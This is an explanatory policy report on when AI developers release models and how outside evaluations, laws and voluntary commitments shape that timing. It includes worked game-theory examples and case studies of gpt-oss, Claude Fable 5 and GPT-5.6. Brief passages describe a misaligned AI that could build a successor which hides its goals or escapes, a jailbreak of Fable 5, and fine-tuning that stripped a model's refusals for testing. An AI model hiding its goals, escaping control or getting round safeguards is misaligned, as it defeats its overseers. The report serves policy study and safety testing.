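Users lose whatever the new system would have done for them beyond what their current one does. The developer loses revenue, but its customers would have paid that money out of their own gains, so adding it to the users' full benefit would count it twice. The developer may also lose customers to a rival that releases first. This can be the developer's biggest loss, but most of it is the rival's gain. If the rival is less careful, its success may make harm more likely.

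Suppose the developer loses 5 for each week of delay, and 3 of that goes to rivals. The evaluation is still worth 30.5, so the developer would wait at most six weeks. For everyone combined, waiting up to 15 weeks would be worthwhile, because the rivals' gain offsets part of the developer's loss and leaves a combined loss of only 2 a week.

The argument about careless rivals is the hardest to judge. A rival that would release anyway does most of its harm whether or not the first developer waits, so only the extra harm caused by the delay counts against waiting. In the worked example, a four-week wait is worth 22.5. To outweigh that, the delay would have to raise the chance that the rival causes a loss of 1,000 by more than 2.25 percentage points. That could happen if the rival gained enough customers and money to build something more dangerous, but a developer that uses this argument should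 be able to explain how a four-week delay would have so large an effect.

Customers can lose a lot from much longer delays. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI at its usual pace. In the version with the smallest loss, the laboratory spends 7.5 months on safety and customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service. If safety research is much less productive than expected, customers lose 13% of the five-year value under a more demanding plan, and all of the value over the first two years. That plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

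### How long does a lead last?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of AI capability. GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long, according to the group's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. A four-week evaluation would use up more than half of that time.

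A developer won't necessarily lose half its sales by waiting. The median counts models rather than companies, so a developer may have lost the lead to its own next model, and customers who have built their work around one system don't switch every seven weeks.

The lead over foreign rivals has lasted longer. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four months. If every American developer had to wait four weeks, they would give up less than a quarter of the smallest gap. A developer that waited alone would mostly lose ground to its American competitors.

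### Two developers that would both rather wait

Suppose two developers finish similar systems on the same day. Each is in the position of the worked example, bears all the harm from its own system, and could get an outside evaluation in four weeks. If only one waits, the other takes 10 a week from it. Each developer's average gain is then:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait four weeks | 67.5 | 27.5 |
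| Release now | 85 | 45 |

Both prefer waiting together to releasing together, but they face a *prisoner's dilemma*. Releasing now is better for each whatever the other does, so both release and end up 22.5 worse off.

The dilemma arises here because the gain from going first (40) is larger than the value of waiting (22.5). If each developer bore only half the harm, waiting would be worth 2.5 to it, and a much smaller gain from going first would create the dilemma.

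Seeing what the other is doing helps if the developers can also respond. Suppose each promises to release as soon as it sees the other release, and needs a week to do so. Going first then gains only 10, for a total of 55, and waiting is better. But the promise has to be binding. If one developer breaks the agreement after the first week and the other notices a week later, the second would save 20 by releasing immediately but gain 26.5 by finishing its evaluation, so it would prefer to finish. A rival that expected this could release early without fear of an immediate response.

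Waiting can also be the better choice when the developers face the same decision with every new model. Suppose each waits only if the other has waited in every earlier round. Releasing alone then gains a developer 17.5 once and loses it 22.5 in every later round, so waiting is better if it gives each round at least 44% of the weight of the one before. If it expects to gain 200 by going first, perhaps because it thinks this model will decide the race, the required weight rises to 89%. If it expects no later round, it has no future cooperation to lose, and repetition gives it no reason to wait.

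A rule that makes both developers wait gives each 67.5, even if they don't trust each other. Each would still gain if it alone were exempt, and both could lose customers to a third developer that the rule doesn't cover.

### Racing for fear of being left behind

Some release races are easier to stop than those that are prisoner's dilemmas. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers that can release immediately or spend a period testing first. Releasing immediately loses money on average, but a developer that releases a safe system before its rival keeps more than half the market later.

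Suppose a safe system earns 1 in each period, an unsafe one loses 5, and each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A developer that releases alone without testing loses 0.2 on average in the first period. Suppose also that testing is perfect, there is a 72% chance that both systems are safe, and the first developer to release keeps 75% of the market instead of half. Going first then earns an extra 0.18 later (0.72 × 0.25), which is less than the 0.2 loss. But if both developers release immediately, they split the market and each loses only 0.1 in the first period, which is less than the 0.18 it would lose later by letting its rival go first. Each developer should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do, whether that is releasing or waiting.

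Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". Both developers do better if both wait, and a believable announcement that the other is waiting would be enough to persuade each to wait. If the first developer to release kept 80% of the market, its later gain would rise to 0.216. Each developer would then release regardless of what it expected the other to do, so an announcement would no longer help.

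The more alike the two systems are, the more likely a race becomes, because it is more likely that both will be safe and compete later. But in the model, if testing is imprecise and the systems are very similar, a developer can learn about its own system by watching what happens when its rival releases. Too few developers may then release early, even when the two would earn more in total if both did.

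### Minimum standards and mandatory delays

A government could require systems to meet a standard before release, or make developers wait for a fixed time. Qi (2026) argues in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that the right standard would solve the problem of developers racing to release, but that a fixed delay would make matters worse. The paper is an unreviewed preprint that Qi labels "preliminary and incomplete".

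In Qi's model, a system becomes better and less harmful the longer its developer works on it, though progress slows. The first of two developers to release gets a larger share of the market (70% in the main numerical example), so each wants to release just before the other. The model measures time in arbitrary units.

| Who decides | Release time | Share of the highest possible quality |
|---|---|---|
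| Two competing developers | 0.38 | 32% |
| One developer without rivals | 2.40 | 91% |
| Society | 2.64 | 93% |

Most of the difference comes from the race rather than from developers ignoring harm to others, so a tax equal to the harm delays release only until 0.78. A minimum standard of 93% makes both developers wait until 2.64, because neither can gain by releasing earlier. A higher standard would delay the systems too long.

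The standard works this well partly because the regulator in the model can measure quality exactly. The model also treats a better system as a safer one, although greater ability can make a system more dangerous. In Gan's model, danger rises with capability and only safety research reduces it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also assume that resources spent on speed can't go to safety, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. If danger rises with capability, a standard for general quality might do little to reduce it, so the standard would have to test safety directly.

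Qi's most surprising claim is that requiring developers to wait for a fixed period between announcing that a system is ready and releasing it would make the system worse. Qi concludes that developers would announce earlier by the full length of the delay and release on the same date as before. Qi also assumes that quality is fixed at the announcement, much as a drug company can't change a drug while the FDA reviews it, so developers would have less time to improve the system.

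That conclusion doesn't follow from Qi's equations. If a developer announces at time a, the delay is Δ and the discount rate is r, its payoff includes the factor

e^(−r(a + Δ)) = e^(−rΔ) × e^(−ra)

The delay multiplies the payoffs from going first and going second by the same factor, e^(−rΔ). The factor cancels when the developer compares the two payoffs, so the developer announces at 0.38, as it would with no delay, and releases the same system later. Qi's appendix also divides out the factor but still gives the earlier announcement date.

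The correction reverses the result in the numerical example. Qi reports that a delay of about 0.19 lowers the value to society from −0.587 to −1.144. With the correct announcement date, the delay instead raises it slightly, to −0.576, because it postpones the early release, which does more harm than good.

Qi also says that a delay would improve quality if developers could keep working while they waited. In the model, this is true only if the delay is longer than 0.38, or if a developer needs a finished system before it can announce. Otherwise, developers could announce early, keep working and release at 0.38 as before.

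A mandatory delay could still make the released system worse if the developer has a fixed launch date. If it has promised customers a system on December 1 and the evaluation takes four weeks, it has to submit the system by November 3 and loses four weeks of improvements. Letting it change the system during the evaluation would avoid this, but the results might no longer apply to what it releases. As a compromise, the developer could freeze the model but keep improving the filters and monitoring around it, which the evaluator would test last.

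### A system can be in use before its release

In these models, a system does no good or harm until its release. But *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. A developer that waits loses sales, but it can still use the system to write code and help build the next model. The developer may therefore fall less far behind its rivals in research than its release date suggests.

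*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) uses this to argue against holding back releases. Its main concern is that an AI system, or a few people who control one, could seize power. If a company automates its AI research with a misaligned system, that system may build a more capable successor that shares its goals. By the time the company considers releasing the successor, it may be too late to intervene, because the successor might hide its goals or escape, and the company would be under pressure from competitors to release it.

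Meanwhile, the delay widens the gap between what the company can use and what everyone else can see. Outsiders have less time to understand the new abilities, and fewer people can use them for defence or safety research. The essay's example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on February 24, 2026 and still hadn't released to the public four months later. Giving selected partners access provides only a small part of the benefit of a public release, according to the essay.

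The essay tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also says that public release helps rivals with their own AI research, which may be the strongest argument for delay.

The objection is much stronger for some dangers than for others. Holding back a release helps directly if the main danger is that criminals will use the system to attack hospitals, but it does very little if the danger comes from the developer's own use.

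In the worked example, suppose half the harm from a dangerous system comes from internal use, which continues whatever the evaluator finds. Holding back the release can prevent only the other half. The calculation is therefore the same as for a developer that bears half the harm, and a four-week wait is worth only 2.5. If three-quarters of the harm comes from internal use, even a one-week wait isn't justified.

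### Evaluating before internal use

The developer could instead do the evaluation before internal use begins. If it is just as accurate at that stage, it could prevent both kinds of harm and would be worth the full 30.5. It would also delay the benefits of internal use, so each week would subtract more than 2. If half the harm is internal, a four-week evaluation before internal use is better than one before release as long as each week subtracts less than 7.

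*Beware delaying public deployment* goes further for systems that can nearly or fully automate AI research, suggesting that companies release them to the public before using them for their own research. That would give outsiders a chance to find problems first, but releasing a system publicly first would be a bad idea if criminals could easily misuse it.

Evaluating a system before internal use is harder than it sounds. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three gaps in European and American rules and proposals from 2025.

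The first is about what the rules cover. Some apply only when a system leaves the company, and others mention "extensive" internal use without defining it. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment at all.

Second, internal systems keep changing. A company might assess a system in January, then train it further and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March it could be far more capable, although no single change seemed large enough to require another assessment. There may also be no clear day when an experiment becomes routine use.

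The third gap is information. A public release produces user complaints, press reports and outside research, but regulators may not know that an internal system exists. Regulators can demand details under some laws, but they first have to know what to ask for and which company to ask.

An evaluator would also have to test the version that employees use. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which don't refuse harmful requests, and may let systems change code or start training runs. A good result for the public version is little evidence that this internal use is safe. Secrecy also makes agreements between rivals harder to check, because a developer can see when a competitor releases a system but not when its staff start using one.

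### Anthropic's condition for pausing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from February 24, removed the company's promise to pause development or delay deployment if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

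GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes two main reasons the company gave for replacing its old policy. First, if Anthropic slowed down while others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research. Second, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Qi quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued.

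Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause even if its rivals didn't.

Critics think the earlier promises meant more than that. One commenter on Karnofsky's post quotes the line "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development" from an earlier text. The commenter concedes that this doesn't explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thinks it would be odd to read it as applying only if others delayed too. Qi treats the change as evidence that voluntary commitments fail under competition.

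Anthropic's second reason has a drawback. If bad results don't force a developer to pause, it can report them more freely, but they are also less likely to change what it does, so there is less reason to wait for them.

A lead condition makes sense for one developer in the two-developer game, since a company whose rivals can't release for months loses little by waiting. But the condition gives the rivals no reason to wait, because they don't have the lead. A promise to pause if they also pause would give them a reason. Leads may also be too short to allow much delay. A seven-week lead would cover a four-week evaluation, but not several months of work on a serious problem.

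## Which laws and commitments make a developer wait?

Anthropic could revise its promise to pause, so such a promise may hold only if somebody outside the company enforces it. Few rules provide outside enforcement for release decisions. In early December 2026, no American law made a developer wait for an outside evaluator's result, and the nearest European equivalent was a voluntary code with exceptions. Other laws and promises involve outside evaluators, but not at release. A developer could hire an auditor every year and still release each model the day it finishes its own tests.

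### Two ways out of the European Code

The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, according to NPR. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further, but its safety chapter applies only to companies whose general-purpose models carry *systemic risk* (European Commission, 2025). These are broadly the most capable models, whose failures could do damage across the European market. Companies can follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

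Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators assess these models as part of the risk assessment they complete before putting a model on the market. A summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find evaluators despite reasonable efforts.

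The exception for comparable models makes some sense. In the worked example, a four-week evaluation isn't worth the delay once the chance of danger is below 2.2%, and a model that barely differs from a thoroughly tested one may well be that safe. But the developer that wants to release the model also judges whether it is comparable.

The exception for failed searches is more worrying than its wording suggests, because so few organisations do this work. A developer that starts looking a week before launch and offers four days of access may well find nobody. If that counts as a reasonable effort, a developer could keep the promise without waiting for an independent evaluation.

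The developer chooses the evaluators, but it must give them fairly deep access, including to the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Apollo Research had less access when it tested GPT-6 Astra, since it couldn't see the chain of thought of the older model it wanted to use for comparison. The evaluators can't veto the release, and they may need the developer's permission to publish because they must follow strict confidentiality rules.

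Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model and order a recall. A developer that skips the outside evaluation therefore risks these measures after release rather than a refusal beforehand, though the threat is much weaker for open-weight models.

### American reviews before release

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days.

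The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose and who may get it well before the public does. The review therefore works well as a step before a period of early access for defenders. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, which these organisations might otherwise be the last to receive.

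But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offers two days, or none, breaks no rule. The order also prohibits using this framework to create a compulsory licence or permit. Outsiders can't easily check how the reviews work, either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the administration had finalised the testing framework in August without publishing it.

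An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the White House pulled that draft in May, after the president reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies competing with Chinese ones.

The shorter period is easier to defend than it may look. In the worked example, a 30-day evaluation is worth 21.9 after the loss from delay, while a 90-day evaluation of the same accuracy is worth only 4.8. Even if the extra time let the evaluator catch every dangerous system, the longer wait would be worth 14.8, still less than the shorter one. To close that gap, the evaluator would also have to avoid about three-quarters of its false alarms. (A much larger loss from a dangerous release could change this.)

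CAISI's reviews also depend on the developers' consent. The reviews focus on cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) reports that by May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway doubts that CAISI is independent of the industry, partly because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government.

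CAISI sometimes sees unreleased models without their safeguards, but it can't block a release. It no longer publishes its reports, so a deployer that didn't develop the model can't rely on reading CAISI's findings.

### Audits and disclosure in the states

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, regardless of when a developer releases its models. A developer that releases a new model every two months could put out most of them before the next audit begins. The audit may still improve how the company tests all its models, but the company can't wait for the audit's findings on a particular model before releasing it.

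New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. This gives customers and officials more information, but it doesn't require developers to get results from an independent evaluation before release.

Two California bills deal with evaluators. Early versions of SB 813 let private verification bodies certify developers that chose to apply, and early versions of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with the state. A register could help a hospital tell a qualified auditor from one that favours the developer, but it wouldn't give the hospital a report to read before it adopts a system.

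Congress could also override some of these state rules. A Senate draft from September would do so while letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only less strict state laws.

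### Promises from the companies

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: the company's own safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

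Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is different from assessing whether the next model is dangerous, because an auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring catches hacking attempts without testing the model due for release next week.

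Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. The accord's published terms don't specify how much the auditor sees or promise a public report. The board committee must make sure the problems the auditor finds get fixed. In principle it could delay a release to do that, but the accord doesn't require a finished audit before each release.

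The companies have also committed to these steps whether or not the law requires them, but outsiders have no obvious way to enforce those commitments. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

Anthropic lets Accenture's evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. NPR describes him only as interested in such a setup.

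Embedded evaluators could solve the problem of delay because they can start while the developer is still training the model. If they finish when the developer's own tests do, the evaluation in the worked example is worth the full 30.5 instead of 22.5. They could also examine a system before staff start to use it, which an evaluator who arrives just before the public release cannot do.

But the developer chooses these evaluators and can reduce their access or end the arrangement. NPR's account mentions no power for Accenture's staff to stop a release and no right to publish a bad finding. The two companies' press releases also didn't address Accenture's other business with Anthropic. An evaluator who has full access but can't share findings outside the developer may help the developer a lot while leaving a separate deployer no better informed.

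### The case for a compulsory gate

A compulsory gate would forbid release until an outside body had examined the system. Some developers want one. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for independent assessment and evaluation gates before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. This needn't be a pose, because in the two-developer game a rule that makes both companies wait leaves each of them better off. (Such a rule would also suit large companies if smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply.)

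A rule that blocks a release after a bad evaluation result could also protect third parties when the developer bears too little of the harm to stop the release voluntarily.

Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that laws should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. If a developer needed a completed evaluation to release anything, evaluators would also have more bargaining power. An evaluator offered four days could refuse and ask for 20. The developer could still look for a less demanding evaluator, so the law would also need to set minimum terms or rules for choosing the evaluator.

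Hatheway compares AI with medicines, which companies have to test in clinical trials under the FDA's rules. The comparison supports requiring approval before release, but it doesn't quite support waiting for an independent evaluation, because the drug company usually pays for and runs the trials itself while the regulator checks the design and the evidence. For AI, an outside body might approve the developer's tests before they start and then review every result.

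The bipartisan American AI Security Act, introduced in the House on November 10, would make developers wait for an NSA review before deploying covered models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the NSA access to the models, their training information, their safety tests and their deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment, and a substantial change to the model would require a new review.

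### Capacity, politics and false comfort

If the government misses its deadline, the bill lets the developer release the system anyway. This stops officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it also means that developers can release models before the review is finished when reviewers have too much work.

A team that needs four weeks to review each model can finish 13 a year. If developers submit 14 every year, the backlog keeps growing until the team gets more staff or shortens its reviews. In the worked example, if reviews take the full 60 days and more than 44% end without a result for reasons unrelated to the system's safety, requiring them does more harm than letting developers release immediately.

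Evaluators have limited capacity. CAISI's successor, CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Hatheway adds that most researchers who could evaluate advanced systems work for the companies that build them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that private evaluators lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a reason to give the NSA a role, but doing so wouldn't increase the number of experts.

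Political control is harder to fix with money. CAISI hired a director in April 2026 who was out within days, and the replacement lasted a few months. An administration with the power to approve models could let a favoured company's model through or hold up a critic's. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects to leaving model safety to executive discretion and secrecy. Outsiders would find a classified NSA review especially difficult to challenge.

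Anthropic has proposed a narrower power to block releases. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and report imminent serious risks within 72 hours. Only the department could try to stop a model, and it would have to convince a federal judge in Washington that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model could foreseeably and soon do over $1 billion of damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt.

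The judge is a sensible protection against political favouritism. But the draft doesn't require every developer to wait. If the regular review comes after a release, the model is already in use while the department prepares its case. The standard is also demanding, and the company proposing it would be among those it governs. Stopping smaller harms that build up slowly would require a different law.

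A 60-day review of every leading American model would use up about half the smallest lead over Chinese models that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. The loss would be smaller if the government began its review during training, or required it only for models that could cause the worst damage.

Approval may also make people careless. Suppose customers are wary of unapproved systems and use them in ways that limit the loss from a dangerous one to 500. Releasing immediately is then worth 70 on average. With a four-week gate and the same caution, the average rises to 72.5. But if customers trust the government's approval so much that the loss goes back to 1,000, the average with the gate falls to 67.5, which is worse than releasing immediately.

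People could easily trust a government approval more than they should. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. A test may confirm that an agent booked the right flight but miss a serious mistake it made while booking it. An approval would be safer to rely on, though less reassuring, if it stated what the reviewers tested and what they couldn't test.

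These objections favour requiring a narrow review before release, with enough reviewers, a firm deadline and a way to challenge decisions in court. They are weaker arguments for leaving every decision to the developer, who has the most to gain from a quick release. Delay and false reassurance also matter less for open weights, because their release can't be undone.

On December 4, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas for regulating AI could become law. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of AI legislation uncertain.

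| Instrument | Timing of the outside check | Evaluator | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Before release, with two exceptions | Qualified outsiders whom the developer chooses | The developer decides, but the Commission can act under the AI Act |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access | US government | No power to block release |
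| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | Often before release | CAISI, now CAISSI | The developer decides |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | Auditor | No release has to wait for the annual audit |
| New York RAISE Act | None required before release | None | Disclosure and incident reports instead |
| California SB 813, early versions | When a developer seeks certification | Private verification body | The developer may not get certification |
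| California AB 1405, early versions | Whenever an audit takes place | Auditor enrolled with the state | No power to block release |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No fixed point before release | Independent auditor or evaluator | A board committee oversees repairs |
| Embedded evaluators (voluntary) | Potentially from training onwards | Accenture at Anthropic | The developer decides |
| American AI Security Act (proposed) | Before release, for up to 60 days | NSA | The developer must generally follow the recommendations |
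| Anthropic's draft bill (proposed) | Regular reviews | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The department can ask a judge to stop the model |

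## How have developers timed releases and outside evaluations in practice?

Few rules require developers to wait, so they mostly choose their own release dates and don't have to explain them. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026. Both companies held back several models, but usually because of their own tests or because the US government wanted them to.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

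In April 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI would release its first open-weight model since GPT-2 within months. The company postponed the launch in June and again in July, days before it was due. The second time, Altman gave no new date and said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). His reason for caution, quoted by Silicon UK, was that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on August 5 (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025), about three weeks later than planned.

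In OpenAI's main safety test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), staff acted as attackers. They trained the larger version to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further on either biology or hacking challenges. Even after this training, it did not reach "High", the level of danger that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats as needing strong safeguards.

METR, SecureBio and an outside expert, Daniel Kang, reviewed this method. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from an older model that OpenAI had treated the same way. They also had an hour to question the researchers. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked urgent.

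The most important changes concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a set of laboratory instructions. It was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 model hadn't already outscored the experts. The reviewers wanted to know whether gpt-oss had scored badly only because OpenAI hadn't trained it for the task. OpenAI added training data with deliberate errors and wrote a similar test from unpublished laboratory procedures, so that the model couldn't have seen the answers. The model still scored below the experts on both tests.

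OpenAI also separated refusals from genuine failures and showed how scores rose with more attempts. It rejected three of the urgent recommendations:

- It didn't let the model keep the best of several attempts in every test, because it expected little further gain.
- It kept ProtocolQA in its criteria, although a reviewer thought the test covered real laboratory problems poorly.
- It didn't calculate how far gpt-oss could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give, because those models rarely refused the harmless substitute questions in its tests.

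METR (2025) was fairly satisfied with the changes but not with OpenAI's explanation of its danger threshold. METR had asked what result would make OpenAI classify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't share them, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had kept to them.

In the review, OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The July delay was about that long, so the review might explain it, but the extra tests that Altman announced could explain it just as well, and METR's account doesn't mention the delay.

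Waiting also changed how much gpt-oss would add to the danger from models that anyone could already download. SecureBio compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, then the most capable open-weight model, and found that gpt-oss generally did better. While the testing continued, the developers of Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 released those models' weights. OpenAI itself compared gpt-oss with these newer models and concluded that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced what open models could do in biology. This may well be right, but OpenAI's own comparison had replaced the outside one by the time of the release.

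### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and then voluntarily limited access to selected defenders, including Mozilla. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training because it didn't yet pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

On June 9, fifteen weeks after it began using Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic released two versions of a new model with comparable abilities. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer.

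The US government, AISI and several private organisations tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Together with Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours trying to get around the safeguards. None of them found a universal *jailbreak*, a single trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

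Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in defensive work, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 it banned all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both versions off for everyone that evening.

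Anthropic complied but objected. The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail, and at first the government described its evidence only verbally. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5. If that is correct, the ban prevented very little harm. But this is the company's account of its own product, and the government hasn't published an equally detailed one.

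On June 26, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies resume using Mythos 5. On June 30, it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which had lasted 18 days, and users regained access the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

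Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both sets extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to say what the 18 days achieved. The filter fixed one weakness, but CAISI's reported finding on the old safeguards doesn't suggest that the weakness justified a recall.

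In the worked example, an 18-day delay subtracts about 5 whether it comes before or after launch. A suspension also interrupts the work of everyone who relies on the system, so the same dispute would have done less damage in May. Anthropic has since promised the government more access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release.

It also proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would cover how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still takes and how easily people could learn the technique. In June, the two sides had not agreed on how to decide whether the Amazon finding was serious enough to justify removing the model.

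### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was ready to announce GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. On June 26, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the group included around 20 organisations, all approved by the government. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

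By then, OpenAI had concluded from its own tests that the flagship version, Sol, was below its "Critical" level for hacking. Sol had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the pieces needed to exploit them, but had not built a complete attack on its own. OpenAI had also used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The outside evidence was less complete, since SecureBio tested Sol's biology safeguards only after this limited release.

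OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it didn't want this kind of government process to become normal, because it kept the model from users and defenders who needed it. The delay was still useful to OpenAI, because outside experts kept trying to break the safeguards and early customers could report when filters blocked legitimate work. But twenty approved organisations are unlikely to include a criminal, so two weeks without incident among them would reveal little about misuse.

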